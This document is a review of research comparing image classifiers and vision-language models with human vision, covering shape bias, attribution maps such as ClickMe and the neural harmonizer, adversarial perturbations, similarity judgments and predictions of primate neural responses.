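Five networks are too few to establish a trend. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?*, compared 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including accuracy, shape bias and the number of adjustable parameters. They based their measure of object focus on how much accuracy a model loses when the background comes from another class. They also measured robustness to adversarial perturbations, to corruptions such as noise, and to changes of domain such as sketches. They divided each robustness score by the model's ordinary accuracy so that it would not rise automatically with accuracy.

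More accurate models tended to have better object focus, a higher shape bias, and more robustness to changes of domain and to adversarial perturbations. This suggests that the more accurate of two models will often be the one that relies less on backgrounds and more on shape, as people do. Tsipras and colleagues' toy model would suggest the opposite correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness. But the models differed in size and training data, so a trade-off could still exist for any one model. Adversarial training lowered average accuracy from 82% to 74%.

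Accuracy was also strongly correlated with fairness, which here means only that a model is about equally accurate on all of ImageNet's classes. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because accuracy can vary less between classes when its average is closer to 100%. The standard deviation between classes can be as high as 43 points when the average is 75%, but no higher than 30 when the average is 90%.

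Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its chance of being right, shows no clear relationship with accuracy. Hesse and colleagues write that calibration error falls as accuracy rises, but they also list the only three qualities significantly correlated with calibration error, and accuracy is not among them. More accurate models tend to do worse on size because they need more parameters.

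Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well they handle altered images. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 networks after standard training and after a modern recipe with 600 passes through the data. Average accuracy was 79% after standard training and 80% after the modern recipe, but on corrupted pictures the networks kept 50% of their accuracy after standard training and only 6% after the modern recipe. Burgert and colleagues' modern ResNet-50 used a recipe from the same publication, and it coped much better with shuffled tiles than the ResNet-50 with basic training. They suggest this may be because some alterations used in training resemble shuffling, so doing well on shuffled pictures may not carry over to other kinds of damage.

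Hesse and colleagues caution that a higher shape bias is not always better, because texture may be useful for some tasks. Their overall score counts it as an improvement, mainly for consistency with earlier studies and because people favour shape, but users can reduce or reverse its weight. A model with a higher shape bias also may not be more human-like in other ways. Adversarial training raised average shape bias from 0.29 to 0.72 but barely changed object focus, which went from 0.94 to 0.93.

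### Familiar things with one detail changed

Vision-language models can also use facts learned from text. A model that recognises a puma and has learned that pumas have four legs can answer "four" without counting. On ordinary pictures, its answers would match those of someone who counted.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, separated the two by changing the number of parts. They used image generators and code to make pictures such as five-legged mammals, an Adidas logo with four stripes, and chessboards with a row missing, and rejected poor ones by hand. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to count the altered parts.

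All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and about 76% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. Their accuracy was 2% for animals with an extra leg. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark.

Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy to 38%. In a separate test, a simple classifier identified the leg count from the output of a model's image-processing component with 95% accuracy. As with shape in AlexNet, the information was available, but the final answer did not reflect it. Vo and colleagues found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok 4, but these results don't show how well the stronger models released since would do.

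*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) included invented objects to reduce the role of prior knowledge. People and five vision-language models saw an object with a made-up name, then an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the name still applied. People and models were both most sensitive to changes in shape, especially missing or added parts, and much less to changes in colour. But the models accepted many objects that people rejected. Halfway through the sequences in which parts were removed or shapes were distorted, people's average rating was below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6.

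Some of this leniency may be a tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues showed one of the models two completely different objects, it still agreed in 30% of cases that both could have the same name. People and models can therefore rank the importance of cues similarly but differ on which objects belong to a class.

### What an altered picture can prove

If a classifier's answer changes when only the background changes, the background affected that answer. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the background had no effect. Suppose a classifier answers "cow" whenever it detects either a cow's outline or grass. Removing only the grass or only the outline from a picture of a cow in a pasture leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that removes one cue at a time would show no reliance on either. Burgert and colleagues also removed two cues at once from everyday photographs. Networks did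 best when only shape remained, did worse with only texture, and failed almost completely with only colour. Putting cues in conflict can reveal a dependence that removal misses, so there is reason to use both methods even though they measure different things.

None of these pictures is natural, and a network that has never seen a cat with elephant skin or a shuffled car may respond to it in a way that has little to do with how it classifies ordinary photographs. The 14 points that ResNet-50 lost even with matching backgrounds show that this problem is real. People may simply cope better with strange pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the edges between shuffled tiles could themselves have affected the networks.

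This objection makes it harder to say which cue caused a failure, but it does not make accuracy a better measure of agreement. If a person and a network used the same features in the same way, they would give the same answers to strange pictures too, apart from random slips. When one answers "cat" and the other "elephant", they differ in how they classify pictures, even if they agreed on every photograph in the test set. Whether this matters in practice depends on how often similar conflicts occur outside the laboratory. Cows do sometimes stand on beaches, for example, although cats with elephant skin do not exist.

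## Comparing the image regions that matter to people and to models

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty that unnatural pictures introduce by using unaltered photographs and mapping which parts matter to people and which matter to the model. A model's attribution map shows how strongly each part of an image influences its decision. If people recognise a cow by its head and the model's map is strongest on the grass, people and the model probably rely on different features, even if both answer "cow".

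### How people mark the regions they need

Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017), in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, used an online game called Clicktionary to map the image regions that matter to people. One player, the teacher, saw a photograph, while the other, the student, saw a blank square. The teacher dragged the mouse over the parts most likely to help the student name the object, and small patches of the photograph appeared on the student's screen until the student typed the right name. The teacher couldn't pause or jump around the picture, which made it harder to give hints through the outline of the revealed area. The researchers averaged over pairs of players to find how often teachers revealed each pixel. For a picture of glasses, the frame mattered more than the lenses.

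The players agreed closely. When the researchers split them into random halves, the maps from the two halves correlated at 0.88 on one set of pictures and 0.79 on another. But finding two players at the same time was difficult, and the game covered only a few hundred pictures.

In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced the student with a neural network. In their game, ClickMe, the player sees a photograph labelled with the name of its class and paints over the most informative parts. The player gets more points the sooner the network recognises the object from those parts, and the round ends if the network has not recognised it within seven seconds. In total, 1,235 players made 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet pictures. They mostly marked the faces of animals and the fronts of vehicles.

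Linsley and colleagues found no sign that players had learned to mark what the network needed instead of what people need. The 200 most frequent players succeeded in 53.64% of rounds in the first half of their games and 53.61% in the second half. On ten pictures that appeared in both games, the ClickMe and Clicktionary maps had a correlation of 0.59. Single ClickMe maps are fairly noisy, however. Two players' maps of the same picture had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of two different pictures.

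The researchers also tested whether the marked regions were enough for recognition. They gave 120 people about half a second to decide whether a picture contained an animal, and showed only the picture's most important parts. People reached their best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible when the parts came from ClickMe maps, but needed the full image when the parts came from a map of what draws the eye.

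The marked regions are therefore enough for people to recognise many objects, but people may also use other regions when they can see the whole picture. ClickMe players already knew the answer and marked the regions they thought would help someone else. They might have left out the grass around a cow even if it had helped them recognise the animal.

### From gradients to an agreement score

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the human maps with attribution maps from 84 networks. If $f(x)$ is a network's score for a class on picture $x$, its map is the gradient

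$$G(x)=\nabla_x f(x)$$

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Pixels with large gradients count as important. The method has no settings to adjust, so the researchers could apply it the same way to every network.

For each picture, they ranked the pixels by importance in both maps and calculated the correlation $\rho_i$ between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They averaged this over $N$ pictures and divided by $\rho_{\text{human}}$, the correlation between maps from two random halves of the players:

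$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{\rho_{\text{human}}}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i$$

The human ceiling $\rho_{\text{human}}$ was 0.66 for ClickMe, so an agreement of 38% means an average correlation of about 0.25.

Some of this agreement arises because photographers tend to place objects near the centre. To measure this effect, Fel and colleagues averaged the human maps and used the result as the map for every picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better than this fixed map.

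### Accuracy and agreement in 84 networks

On the ClickMe pictures, DenseNet121, a convolutional network, agreed most with people, at 38%. Agreement declined among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt, the most accurate, matched 85.8% of ImageNet's labels, but its agreement with people was only 22%. BagNet33 had the same agreement with an accuracy of 63%.

Fel and colleagues describe this trade-off with a frontier rather than a single correlation coefficient. The frontier consists of the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and agreement with people. Beyond DenseNet121, the more accurate networks on the frontier agree with people less. The frontier includes only the best available combinations, so an accurate network could still agree with people more than a less accurate one does. The researchers found a similar trade-off with the Clicktionary maps.

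Even if two maps matched perfectly, the observers could be using the same region differently. A person might recognise a cow's head by its outline and a network by its fur, but both maps would highlight the head. To compare how people and networks use the important regions, Fel and colleagues asked 199 people to decide, in about half a second, whether a greyscale picture contained an animal. Each picture showed between 1% and 100% of the object pixels that Clicktionary had identified as important, surrounded by scrambled noise. The researchers measured how quickly accuracy rose as more of the object appeared, and compared the human curve with each network's.

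Here too, the more accurate networks tended to be less like people. BagNet33 came closest, but this result calls for caution because the network adds up evidence from small patches regardless of how they fit together, so it can't recognise an object by its overall shape. It may have done well because noise in one patch does not affect its evidence from another. The experiment measures how much of an important region an observer needs, but doesn't show whether the observer uses the region's outline or its texture.

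The three datasets are also not fully independent, since the experiment used Clicktionary's pictures and maps. The networks' rankings differed across the datasets. Without the networks that the researchers had trained on human maps, agreement on ClickMe had a correlation of 0.77 with agreement on Clicktionary and 0.51 with agreement in the experiment. The correlation between agreement on Clicktionary and agreement in the experiment was only 0.21, which was not significant.

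### What a gradient map can miss

A gradient describes the effect of a small change, which can be very different from the effect of removing something. Suppose the earlier classifier, which answers "cow" for either an outline or grass, has the score $\min(1,\,o+g)$, where $o$ is the evidence from the outline and $g$ is the evidence from the grass. In an ordinary pasture picture, both equal 1. A slight change to either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and the map is blank. But the score would fall to 0 if both the outline and the grass disappeared. The same problem can occur in real networks, which are more complicated, whenever there is more evidence than the answer requires.

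Different attribution methods can also give different results for the same network. The Clicktionary study tested three on VGG16. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the network's output back through its layers to the pixels, gave a correlation of 0.33 with the human maps. Sensitivity analysis, which estimates how the output responds to changes in the picture, gave 0.03. A method designed to locate objects gave 0.10 and 0.06 on two sets of pictures, even though the researchers chose the version that best matched people. A low correlation may therefore reflect the method as well as the network.

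The method may also suit some network designs better than others. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) follows the protocol of Fel and colleagues, but its classifier receives images through a separate pretrained network. Gradients through that network could have dominated the maps, so the paper calculates importance differently.

Noisier gradients in accurate networks could lower their agreement with people even if the networks still relied on the same regions. As part of testing this, Fel and colleagues shrank the maps by factors of 4 and 16, which averages out fine noise, and the trade-off between accuracy and agreement remained. Pixel-level noise is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test does not address cases where a gradient is small because the image contains more evidence than the classifier needs.

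A comparison across 84 existing networks also can't show that accuracy itself lowers agreement. The networks differed in design, size, training data and training method, any of which could affect both accuracy and agreement. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports a similar decline but has the same limitation. Fel and colleagues think the most accurate networks may have been exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet.

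The decline also seems to conflict with the finding of Hesse and colleagues that more accurate models usually lose less accuracy when the background changes. Both results could be correct, because a network that relied on a cow's body instead of its face would have low agreement with ClickMe but would not depend on the background. Also, a large gradient in the background shows only that a small change there would affect the score, not that an ordinary change of scenery would alter the answer.

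### Training a network to match the human maps

A more direct test is to train a network to use the human regions and see whether its accuracy suffers. Fel and colleagues did this with the neural harmonizer, a training method that penalises differences between the network's map $G$ and the human map $H$:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left\|z(P_i(G))^+-z(P_i(H))^+\right\|_2+\mathcal L_{\text{labels}}+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

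$P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to one of $L$ sizes, so the network doesn't have to match every pixel of an imprecise human map. The function $z$ rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plus sign keeps only positive values, which are the regions of above-average importance. $\mathcal L_{\text{labels}}$ is the usual cross-entropy penalty for wrong labels, and the last term discourages large network weights $\theta_j$. $\lambda_1$ determines how much the human maps count. Pictures without a human map contribute only to the other terms.

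The researchers trained four networks in this way. A vision transformer's agreement with people on ClickMe rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by about 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNet-B0's agreement with people rose a lot, but its accuracy improved little.

These results are evidence that a network can become more accurate without abandoning the image regions that matter to people. If a network of the same design can improve on both measures, the trade-off among the original networks must come at least partly from how developers train them. We would expect this if ordinary training is underspecified, as D'Amour and colleagues argue.

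An earlier experiment in the ClickMe study had a similar result. Linsley and colleagues added an attention module, which strengthens or weakens the signals from different parts of a picture, to a ResNet-50. Training the module on human maps reduced the network's ImageNet error from 27.3% to 26.2%. Training it on rough boxes around the same regions made almost no difference, so the details of the maps mattered. But in a smaller experiment, a ResNet-50 without the module became slightly more accurate when trained on human maps, yet agreed less with people.

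The harmonizer raises agreement on ClickMe, as expected, since it trains the same gradients that the score uses. The experiment with partly revealed pictures provides better evidence, because the harmonized networks became more like people there too, even though the researchers had not trained them on people's decisions.

A second kind of map for the vision transformer tracks how its layers weight different patches of the image. This map's correlation with the ClickMe maps barely changed, from 0.393 before harmonization to 0.38 afterwards. Fel and colleagues conclude that the harmonizer changed how the network combines information but not where it attends. The result is also another sign that conclusions can depend on the attribution method.

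The harmonized networks might have gained accuracy from a better general training recipe rather than from the human maps. To check this, Fel and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet-50 with the same recipe but without the maps, and both networks matched their published accuracy. Fel and colleagues report no such check for the vision transformer, the network that benefited most.

It is also uncertain whether harmonization would work at the highest accuracies. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, list 14 harmonized networks, including the original four:

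| Harmonized network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with ClickMe |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, six versions | 75.4–75.9% | 71.1–74.5% |
| Vision transformer | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.2% | 45.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.5% | 52.3% |
| MaxViT Tiny, four versions | 78.1–78.6% | 45.3–59.0% |

All 14 agreed more with people than DenseNet121 did, but none reached 79% accuracy, whereas the best network in the original comparison reached 85.8%. When the researchers increased the weight on the human maps from 1 to 10 for MaxViT, agreement rose from 45.3% to 59.0%, while accuracy fell from 78.6% to 78.1%. The drop is small, but it suggests that the harmonizer shifts the trade-off between agreement and accuracy without necessarily removing it.

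### Whether attacks hit the regions people use

An attribution map estimates which pixels would affect a model's answer, whereas a successful adversarial attack changes the answer. Linsley and colleagues attacked 283 networks using the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class. For each picture and network, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the answer, measured its size, and correlated its location with the human map from ClickMe.

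More accurate networks required larger perturbations to fool them, with a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and perturbation size. But the perturbations also matched the regions that people had marked as important less well, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and the degree of match. For MixNet-L, which was 79.0% accurate, the average correlation between perturbations and human maps was 0.38. For the most accurate network, a version of EVA with 89.6% accuracy, it was −0.15, so attacks tended to alter parts of the image that people had not marked.

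Part of this pattern may come from network design. Vision transformers withstood larger perturbations than convolutional networks, but the attacks on them matched the human regions less well. The correlation across all the networks therefore reflects both this difference and any effect of accuracy.

Attacks on harmonized networks matched the human regions better than attacks on any other network. In a picture of a monkey, for example, the attack distorted the face and left the rest mostly untouched. Much of this improvement is expected, because the attack uses gradients to find its perturbation and the harmonizer had trained those gradients to match ClickMe. Fooling harmonized networks also took larger perturbations, which is less predictable from the training method. A harmonized ResNet-50 withstood perturbations averaging 14.7 in size, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained one,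 but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate.

The main results do not seem to depend on one type of attack, since a slower and stronger method ranked the networks similarly in a smaller test with 100 networks and 100 pictures. But an attack shows which changes could alter an answer, not which regions led the network to its original answer. For example, a tiny pattern in the sky might change the answer from "cow" to "camel" even if the network had recognised the cow by its head.

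### Whether people can predict what a model responds to

People may not understand what a network has detected in an image region, even when the network's map highlights a region that they also use. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) examined this in six vision transformers. Two were trained on ImageNet's labels, two (DINOv2 and DINOv3) were trained on images without labels, and two (CLIP and SigLIP) were vision-language models.

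The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each pattern corresponds to one visual feature, such as a wheel. People saw nine pictures that strongly activated a pattern, maps of where it was active, and an artificial image made to activate it. They then clicked where they thought the pattern would be active in a new picture. In a separate task, they described what the pattern responded to. The analysis included 377 people.

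A click on a spot with average activity scored 50, and a click on the most active spot scored 100. The researchers located the activity with RISE, which hides random parts of a picture and records the effect. They then rescored the same clicks with a second method, HSIC.

| Model | Score with RISE | Score with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| Larger label-trained transformer | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| Smaller label-trained transformer | 80.3 | 69.2 |
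| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

The larger label-trained transformer came first with both methods, but the smaller one fell from second place to fourth. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's patterns, although they had the most trouble predicting where those patterns would be active.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and how well people could locate or describe the patterns. The correlations ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, but with only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant, so the study can't rule out a substantial relationship. Comparing individual models is more informative, and shows that models with similar accuracy can differ in how easily people understand their features. DINOv2 and SigLIP were about as accurate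 as CLIP, but with RISE, people scored roughly eight points lower on their patterns than on CLIP's.

The scores also did not correlate significantly with how closely a model's important regions matched those that people mark, although six models are again too few to rule out a correlation. The two need not always go together. For example, people could easily learn that a pattern responds to grass and click on the right part of every new picture, but a classifier that used this pattern to identify cows would still be relying on a shortcut.

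## Comparing similarity judgments and brain responses

An attribution map shows which parts of a picture influence a network's output, but not which pictures the network represents as similar. To compare networks with people on this, researchers check people's similarity judgments against distances between the network's internal representations of the same pictures. They also compare the network's activity with recordings from the brains of monkeys, whose visual system resembles ours. Across the many networks tested in these ways, how agreement changes as accuracy rises depends on the measure.

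### From pictures to distances and predicted neurons

Each unit in a network's layer produces a number when the network processes a picture, and together these numbers form a vector. The usual measure of how alike two pictures are to the network is the cosine similarity of their vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the odd-one-out task, the network's answer is the picture left out of the most similar pair.

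A hypothetical network with one unit each for cows, grass and sand processes the images of the cow in a pasture, the empty meadow and the cow on a beach.

| Picture | Cow | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a pasture | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty meadow | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cow on a beach | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The images of the pasture and the meadow have a similarity of 0.96, and the two images with cows only 0.08, so the network picks the beach as the odd one out. People would pick the meadow. If we multiply the cow unit's output by ten, the similarity of the two cow images rises to 0.90, that of the pasture and the meadow drops to 0.32, and the network picks the meadow too. The network already encoded information about cows, but that information had little effect on the similarity scores.

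Researchers therefore often report two scores. The first uses the network's vectors unchanged. For the second, they fit a matrix $W$ that reweights and mixes the units so that the network's choices match people's as closely as possible, then test it on new pictures. A high score after fitting shows only that the network's features can be linearly recombined to match people's judgments.

Comparisons with the brain usually involve fitting as well. Electrodes record how strongly neurons respond to a set of pictures, and linear regression finds the weights that best predict each neuron's response from the network's units. If $a_j(x)$ is the activity of unit $j$ for picture $x$, the predicted response of neuron $k$ is

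$$\hat r_k(x)=b_k+\sum_j w_{kj}\,a_j(x)$$

The score depends on how well these predictions match the recorded responses to pictures that the regression did not use.

### Which distorted picture is closer

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, used a simpler judgment. People had seen a small patch of a photograph with two distorted versions of it, for example one blurred and one noisy, and had chosen the version that looked closer to the original. The network's activity in several layers was compared for the same images, and its choice was the version that produced activity closer to that produced by the original.

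If a share $p$ of the raters chose the second version, the network scores $p$ for choosing it and $1-p$ for choosing the first. The perceptual score is the average over all patches, times 100. An untrained network scores 64.3, AlexNet 68.9 and people 73.9, so people score only 9.6 points higher than an untrained network.

Kumar and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the size of the patches, which made all the accuracies lower than usual. ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 52.0% and a perceptual score of 68.5. EfficientNet-B5 was more accurate, at 66.3%, but its perceptual score was only 67.2. A ResNet with six layers had a higher perceptual score than both, at 69.1, while ResNets with fewer layers than that had lower accuracies and lower perceptual scores. ResNet-3 and ResNet-200 had similar perceptual scores, although their accuracies were 45 points apart.

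Across 722 networks of different depths, widths and training settings, the perceptual score rose with accuracy at first and then fell. The best scores came from networks with an accuracy of 20% to 40%. Single networks showed the same pattern as they trained. ResNet-200 reached a score of 69.5 in its first few passes through the data but ended at 67.6, although its accuracy kept improving. Tracking one network during training gives better evidence than comparing finished models, because the design and the training pictures stay the same.

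Kumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the fall, but none accounted for it. Comparing pictures as wholes instead of location by location raised the scores, but the curve remained. Networks with low scores were neither less sensitive to the distortions nor more dependent on fine detail. Training on fewer classes narrowed but did not close the gap between ResNet-200 and ResNet-6.

On this measure, making a classifier more accurate can make it agree less with people, and every modern network in its standard form was already more accurate than the level at which agreement peaked. However, the raters were comparing kinds of damage to a picture, such as noise and blur. The results may differ for a task such as judging whether a dog is more like a cat or a candlestick.

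### The odd one out among objects

*Human alignment of neural network representations* covers the second kind of judgment. The researchers used THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 nameable objects, with 1.46 million choices by 5,301 online workers who picked the odd one out of three pictures. Some triplets are easy, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people often disagree about ambiguous ones, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. As a result, no model could match more than about 67% of the choices, while guessing would match 33%.

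The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the share of human odd-one-out choices that a network matched was only 0.099. To check whether the task itself caused this weak correlation, the researchers made triplets from another labelled collection, in which the odd one out was the picture from a different broad class. ImageNet accuracy was highly correlated with success on these triplets. So the more accurate networks were better at grouping pictures by official category, but not at grouping them as people do.

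The researchers then compared networks that differed in one respect at a time. ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives varied substantially in their agreement with people. Networks of different designs trained with the same objective agreed with people about equally, although their accuracies varied a lot. The number of parameters made no difference. Training on captioned images or on very large labelled collections increased agreement with people, at least after the researchers had fitted a linear transformation.

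Fitting raised agreement for most networks, but agreement still correlated only weakly with accuracy, at 0.222. The best networks then matched 60% to 61.5% of the choices, even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. The researchers therefore doubted that more data would close the remaining gap. Two smaller sets of judgments, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity, gave similar results. The networks represented food and animals well but did worse with sports equipment and royal objects.

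A later study, *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023), found that size does matter in a different task, where people learned a rule from examples. In one game, 91 people decided which of two dinosaurs would like each pictured gift, and learned from feedback that one of them liked, say, metal objects. The researchers trained a simple linear model on each of 86 networks' features, using the same sequence of examples, and measured how well it predicted people's choices.

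Vision models tended to predict the choices better if they were larger (correlation 0.48) or trained on more images (0.52). CLIP models ranked highest in both of the study's tasks. Because CLIP models tend to be trained on the most data, Demircan and colleagues also compared networks trained on the same 15 million images with and without captions. Those trained with captions still predicted people's choices better. However, captions add information, so the two groups did not have quite the same amount to learn from.

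These results conflict less than they seem to. A person learning what the dinosaur likes has to find one useful property and ignore the rest. The learning task only requires a network to represent that property clearly, which a large network may do even if its overall measure of similarity differs from people's.

### Retraining networks on human judgments

If accurate classifiers do not also judge similarity as humans do, developers could train them to do so directly. Human similarity judgments are too scarce for this, so *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* used a model to generate more, in a method called AligNet.

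They first fitted a large vision model to the THINGS judgments, including how uncertain people were. This "teacher" matched 61.7% of the human choices on test data, close to the ceiling. They then used the teacher's distances to sort ImageNet pictures into clusters, and drew triplets in which two pictures tended to be more closely related to each other than to the third. For each triplet, the teacher estimated the probability that each picture was the odd one out. They then retrained other networks until their distances gave similar probabilities.

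To test the result, the researchers collected new human judgments at three levels. Some triplets had pictures from broadly different categories, some had pictures from a single category, and some had two pictures from one category and a third from another.

| Triplets | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
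| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Across a category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

(The networks can score higher than people because their target was the majority's answer, which individuals often don't give.)

Before retraining, networks trained to classify did about as well as people across category boundaries, the distinction they had learned from labels. But among broadly different categories, one such classifier, ViT-B, matched only 36.1% of human answers, barely more than guessing. Its vectors for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background.

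After retraining, the networks represented lizards as more similar to other animals. They also became uncertain about more of the triplets that people took a long time to answer. When a retrained network and an unaligned comparison network gave different answers, every person tested agreed more often with the retrained one.

Robustness improved too. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on the networks' features, using one labelled picture per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy also improved on tests where the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of the same classes, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural pictures that models tend to get wrong and people find easier. As with the harmonizer, agreement with people and performance could improve together.

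Some methods of making networks more human-like do not carry over to new tasks. Demircan and colleagues tested three earlier sets of such networks, including harmonized ones, and found no consistent improvement in predicting people's choices while learning.

Any fixed set of distances can also match people's judgments only to a limited extent, because those judgments depend on context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed distances picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. People shown a picture of a deer as context picked the canoe. Letting the context picture change the weights of a network's features improved its match with human choices by up to 15%, and AligNet's networks also improved.

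### Predicting neurons in the visual cortex

A year after AlexNet, Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much like neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing in monkeys and people. For a time, networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted these neurons' responses better. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley and colleagues use three benchmarks to argue that this is no longer true.

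The first was Brain-Score's test on recordings from this region. Among the models that best predicted the neurons' responses at each level of accuracy, predictions improved until ImageNet accuracy reached about 70%, where the models explained about half of the variation in those responses. Above that level, more accurate models predicted the responses less well.

The model at the turning point came from a workshop on improving predictions of the visual cortex, so its designers were not aiming only for accuracy. The peak may therefore be higher than ordinary development would have produced. Anyone can also submit models to Brain-Score, and it is not always clear where those models came from.

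The second benchmark avoids these problems. Linsley and colleagues tested how well hundreds of networks from a standard library, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, predicted neural recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural pictures. They measured accuracy on the multi-label version of ImageNet that Shankar and colleagues had used to test people. On that version, 111 networks, or 30%, were within the human range, and four were above it. As accuracy rose, predictions of the neurons again improved and then got worse. EVA-02, released in 2023 and one of the four networks that outperformed people, predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

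The third benchmark was agreement with the ClickMe maps, which also declined among the most accurate networks.

Linsley and colleagues then examined which properties of the networks explained how well they predicted neural responses. Among the less accurate networks, accuracy and the amount of training data both mattered. Among the more accurate ones, none of the properties they examined mattered, including size, design and type of training data. They conclude that the methods that made networks superhuman are unrelated to the principles of primate vision. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, which shows only that the listed properties didn't explain the differences. They also report that harmonized networks predicted neural responses significantly better, so a decline is not inevitable.

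In the same paper, Linsley and colleagues write that networks' decisions in recognition experiments have repeatedly come closer to people's as accuracy has risen, and that even their patterns of errors have become more human-like. Agreement with people's answers can therefore rise while agreement with neurons or image regions falls.

### Decisions decoded from monkeys and networks

A model may predict neural responses well because of activity unrelated to telling objects apart. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) therefore compares only the part of the activity that helps separate two classes.

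To compare a network with a monkey's brain on pictures of cats and dogs, for example, researchers found the direction in the network's activity that best separates the two classes, then measured how far each picture lies along it. This measures how cat-like or dog-like the picture is to the network. They did the same with the monkey's neurons and correlated the two sets of numbers within each class. A high correlation means that the cats most dog-like to the network are also the most dog-like to the monkey. Classifying every cat correctly does not by itself raise the correlation.

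The recordings came from 100 neurons in each of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures of objects from eight classes. After a correction for noise, the correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. The correlation between the monkeys and 43 ImageNet-trained networks averaged 0.29 and tended to be lower for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between the two measures.

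Adversarially trained networks averaged 0.27, and networks trained on larger collections averaged 0.24. The adversarially trained networks were very similar to each other, at 0.69, so greater similarity among networks doesn't necessarily make them more like a brain.

Qian and colleagues also applied error consistency to the monkey data, fitting a classifier to each set of activity. Error consistency averaged 0.13 between networks and monkeys, 0.23 between pairs of networks, and 0.22 between the monkeys. Earlier studies had found that networks share far more errors with each other than people do. Qian and colleagues attribute much of that difference to how researchers converted ImageNet's thousand classes into 16. On edge drawings, this conversion made the networks strongly favour a few answers, so they often made the same mistakes. The excess largely disappeared when a fitted classifier was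 used instead.

This weakens the claim that networks process images in an unusually uniform way. Still, the networks did give those biased answers, and a fitted classifier shows what their features could support rather than how they normally respond. The monkey results are also limited, because there were only two animals, they viewed the pictures passively, and a picture of a car or a chair may mean less to a monkey than to a person.

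### The case for convergence

The falling curves seem to contradict the convergence hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They surveyed evidence that different networks represent data in increasingly similar ways, and showed that the distances vision models and language models assign between items become more alike as the models grow. They suggest that all these models are approaching one statistical model of reality, because they learn from the same world. If brains have arrived at that model too, more capable networks should resemble brains more. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states this prediction explicitly for language models.

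The strength of the evidence depends on what counts as similarity between two systems. Two networks could have the same local neighbourhoods, with each cow nearest to other cows, but differ in overall arrangement because one places cows as a group near camels and the other places them near buses. Similarly, in AligNet's results before retraining, networks and people agreed well at category boundaries but poorly on broad relations.

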